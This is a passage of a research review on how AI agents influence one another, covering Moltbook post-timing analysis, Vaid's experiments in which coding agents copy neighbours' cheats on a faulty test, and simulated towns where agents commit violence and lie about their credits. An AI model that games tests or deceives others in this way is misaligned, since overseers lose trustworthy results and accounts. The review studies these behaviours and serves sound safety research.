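Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate agents' own behavior from the influence of the people steering them. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. An owner who prompts it by hand will disrupt that pattern. Li measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours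 give 1.5.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Ning Li classes as autonomous. Another 55 per cent scored above 1, which suggests human influence, and the rest were unclear. Moltbook had become famous for agents that discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Ning Li traced six such phenomena to their first posts, none of which came from a clearly autonomous account.

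Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments in Ning Li's data, almost all on a single day. Two of them were also the two most active commenters in the study by Li and colleagues, where they wrote 18 per cent of the comments. So some of the interaction that had no influence was probably spam.

The timing of posts is only a rough guide to who controls an agent. An agent might post irregularly because it waits until it has something to say. A regular schedule doesn't show that an agent formed its own views either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

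The main check on the method is also unconvincing. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours, and agents had to log in again afterwards. Ning Li argues that irregular accounts returned first because regular ones had to wait for their owners to notice. But Li also attributes a later rise in regular accounts to their ability to restart without their owners. These explanations can't both be right, so the 15 and 55 per cent figures are best treated as rough estimates.

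Because its agents have owners, Moltbook is a poor test of what agents do when left alone, but it may be a better guide to the future, since deployed agents will have owners too.

### What changed over five months

Lai and colleagues followed Moltbook until mid-June, concentrating on 30,076 agents that posted regularly. They measured how varied each agent's output was and how much it resembled other agents' output. Over the weeks, agents became more repetitive individually and slightly more similar to one another. A study of the first twelve days could easily have missed such a slow change.

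Growing similarity doesn't prove that agents influenced one another, because similar models may become repetitive in similar ways. Owners also seem to affect how original their agents are. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, owners of the most original agents tended to value novelty, supply unusual material and revise it when the agent repeated itself. Lai and colleagues observed these habits but didn't assign them, so the study can't show that the habits caused the originality.

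On a larger scale, the network looks more human. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and found many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as very unequal activity and attention that fades with time. Unlike on human forums, upvotes did not grow in proportion to the size of a discussion. These patterns don't show whether agents follow norms, and a few spam accounts could also make activity very unequal.

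The most direct sign of a norm comes from a study by Manik and Wang, which *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) summarises. Posts that seemed to contain risky instructions drew more replies that tried to enforce norms. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among agents, describes this enforcement as inconsistent. To establish that a norm exists, researchers would still have to show that these replies changed what agents posted.

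### How cheating spreads

Agents can influence one another without adopting any lasting norm. *Got a Secret?* argues that seeing other agents' behaviour in the prompt is enough to influence an agent. It reports that one agent revealed sensitive details in 27 of 29 messages after reading posts that made such disclosures seem normal.

Vaid's study of programming agents, which could pass a faulty test only by cheating, provides stronger evidence. It consists of 17 experiments with six commercial models, and Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The reported total of 20,111 agents counts an agent once for each round it worked.

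In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one.

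The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may overstate the effect of a cheating neighbour. Agents were more likely to have a cheating neighbour in later rounds, when they had also seen more honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none that saw an empty record. But 14 per cent is far below 44, and agents also copied cheats in Vaid's experiments that changed only what they saw.

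All 12 networks ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect of an accepted cheat appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so adding agents that ran on it might have slowed or stopped the spread of cheating.

The cheating in these networks stopped when the agents moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. In another experiment, agents tackled the second problem in the same conversation as the first. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. The 70 per cent fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. How long bad behaviour lasts may therefore depend on how much text an agent carries from one task to the next.

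Vaid based the predictions on research into descriptive norms, which shows that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. Approval did increase copying, as predicted. But an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Seeing a cheat also teaches an agent how to cheat, a complication that human studies of littering avoid because everyone already knows how to drop litter.

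Warnings limited cheating more than rejection did. When the planted honest agents pointed out the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30.

These results don't contradict the findings from Moltbook. Vaid's agents could not solve their problem honestly, but their neighbours' code solved it. Agents on Moltbook gained little by writing about the same subjects as their neighbours.

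### Fifteen days in five towns

*Emergence World* gives agents more freedom than either the letter game or the programming tasks. Its agents have more than 120 tools, long-term memories and access to live news. They can vote on laws, and they die if they run out of energy. All six authors work for Emergence AI, which built the platform, and argue that AI developers need long tests of this kind. Because they have an interest in that conclusion, it would be especially valuable for others to repeat the work. They have released the prompts and logs.

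The researchers ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days, with the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Confirmed deceptions | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 | 0 |
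| All four mixed | 3 | Medium | 12 | 15 |

The Claude town had no recorded violence or theft but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had run out of credits when the town's accounts showed that it still had some. The count excludes 11 lies that agents told as part of declared experiments. The towns' totals aren't directly comparable, because every agent in the Grok town died within four days and so had less time to lie.

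The Claude town also passed the most laws, with 98 per cent of votes in favour. But the researchers didn't measure whether agents obeyed the laws they passed, so the 32 new articles show only that agents accepted them. Offers to buy votes were also a poor guide to actual vote buying. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns.

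The most important claim is that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The researchers think that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. Grok agents may instead provoke one another, in which case three would cause less trouble than ten. Claude's rate rose from zero to 0.04 per cent, but that was only three actions, all by one agent.

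The researchers ran each town several times and say the broad pattern was consistent, but publish figures for only one run of each. They also chose cheaper models to limit costs, so the results don't show how each company's best model would behave.

### What a result has to survive

Before applying a finding to deployed agents, a researcher should check whether it survives the changes that deployment will bring.

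| Change | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Newer models | Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests, but Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 |
| Mixed models | Grok agents broke far fewer rules in the mixed town |
| Larger groups | A convention that varies between small groups can be the same in every large one |
| More time | Moltbook agents grew slightly more alike over months |
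| Real tasks | Deployed agents often have several aims and no score |

Testing every combination of conditions would be impractical, but a researcher could change one condition at a time to learn which ones matter, then test the combination closest to the planned deployment. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold for future agents than its size. It is reasonable to expect some future agents to copy their teammates' cheating, but there is no reason to expect that 44 per cent will.

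### Replaying the records of real systems

Researchers could also start from a deployed system instead of imitating one. Anagnou and Salge propose using the deployed system's logs to reconstruct its state at a given moment, then running it again from there with one channel of influence blocked. They have not yet tried this.

Suppose many companies' purchasing agents have started paying small suppliers early, and the suppliers' agents rate them publicly. A researcher wants to know whether the ratings keep the purchasing agents paying early.

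1. Restore every agent's model, instructions, memory and messages as they were on a chosen day.
2. Run the system forward several times without changing anything, to check that the replay matches what really happened.
3. Run it again from the same day with the ratings hidden and everything else the same.
4. Compare how often the agents pay early.

In this invented example, agents paid early on 80 per cent of real orders.

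| | Paid early |
|---|---|
| Real system | 80% |
| Replay, nothing changed | 78% |
| Replay, ratings hidden | 41% |

The unchanged replay produces a rate close to the real one, so the reconstruction seems sound. Removing the ratings lowers early payment by 37 points, which suggests that the ratings sustain much of the habit. If the rate had stayed near 78 per cent, the agents might have been paying early because of their training or instructions, or out of a habit that the ratings had established earlier.

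Agents may use the ratings to learn what other companies do, so hiding them removes information as well as rewards and penalties. A better test would leave the ratings visible but tell agents that the ratings no longer affect future business, much as Vaid changed only the label on a cheat.

A replay also becomes less reliable the longer it runs. If an agent pays late only in the replay, the logs won't contain the complaint the human supplier would have made. The researcher then has to simulate the supplier, and needs human data to do it well. Companies may also have withdrawn the original model by the time of the replay, and may be unwilling to share logs that contain customers' messages and prices.
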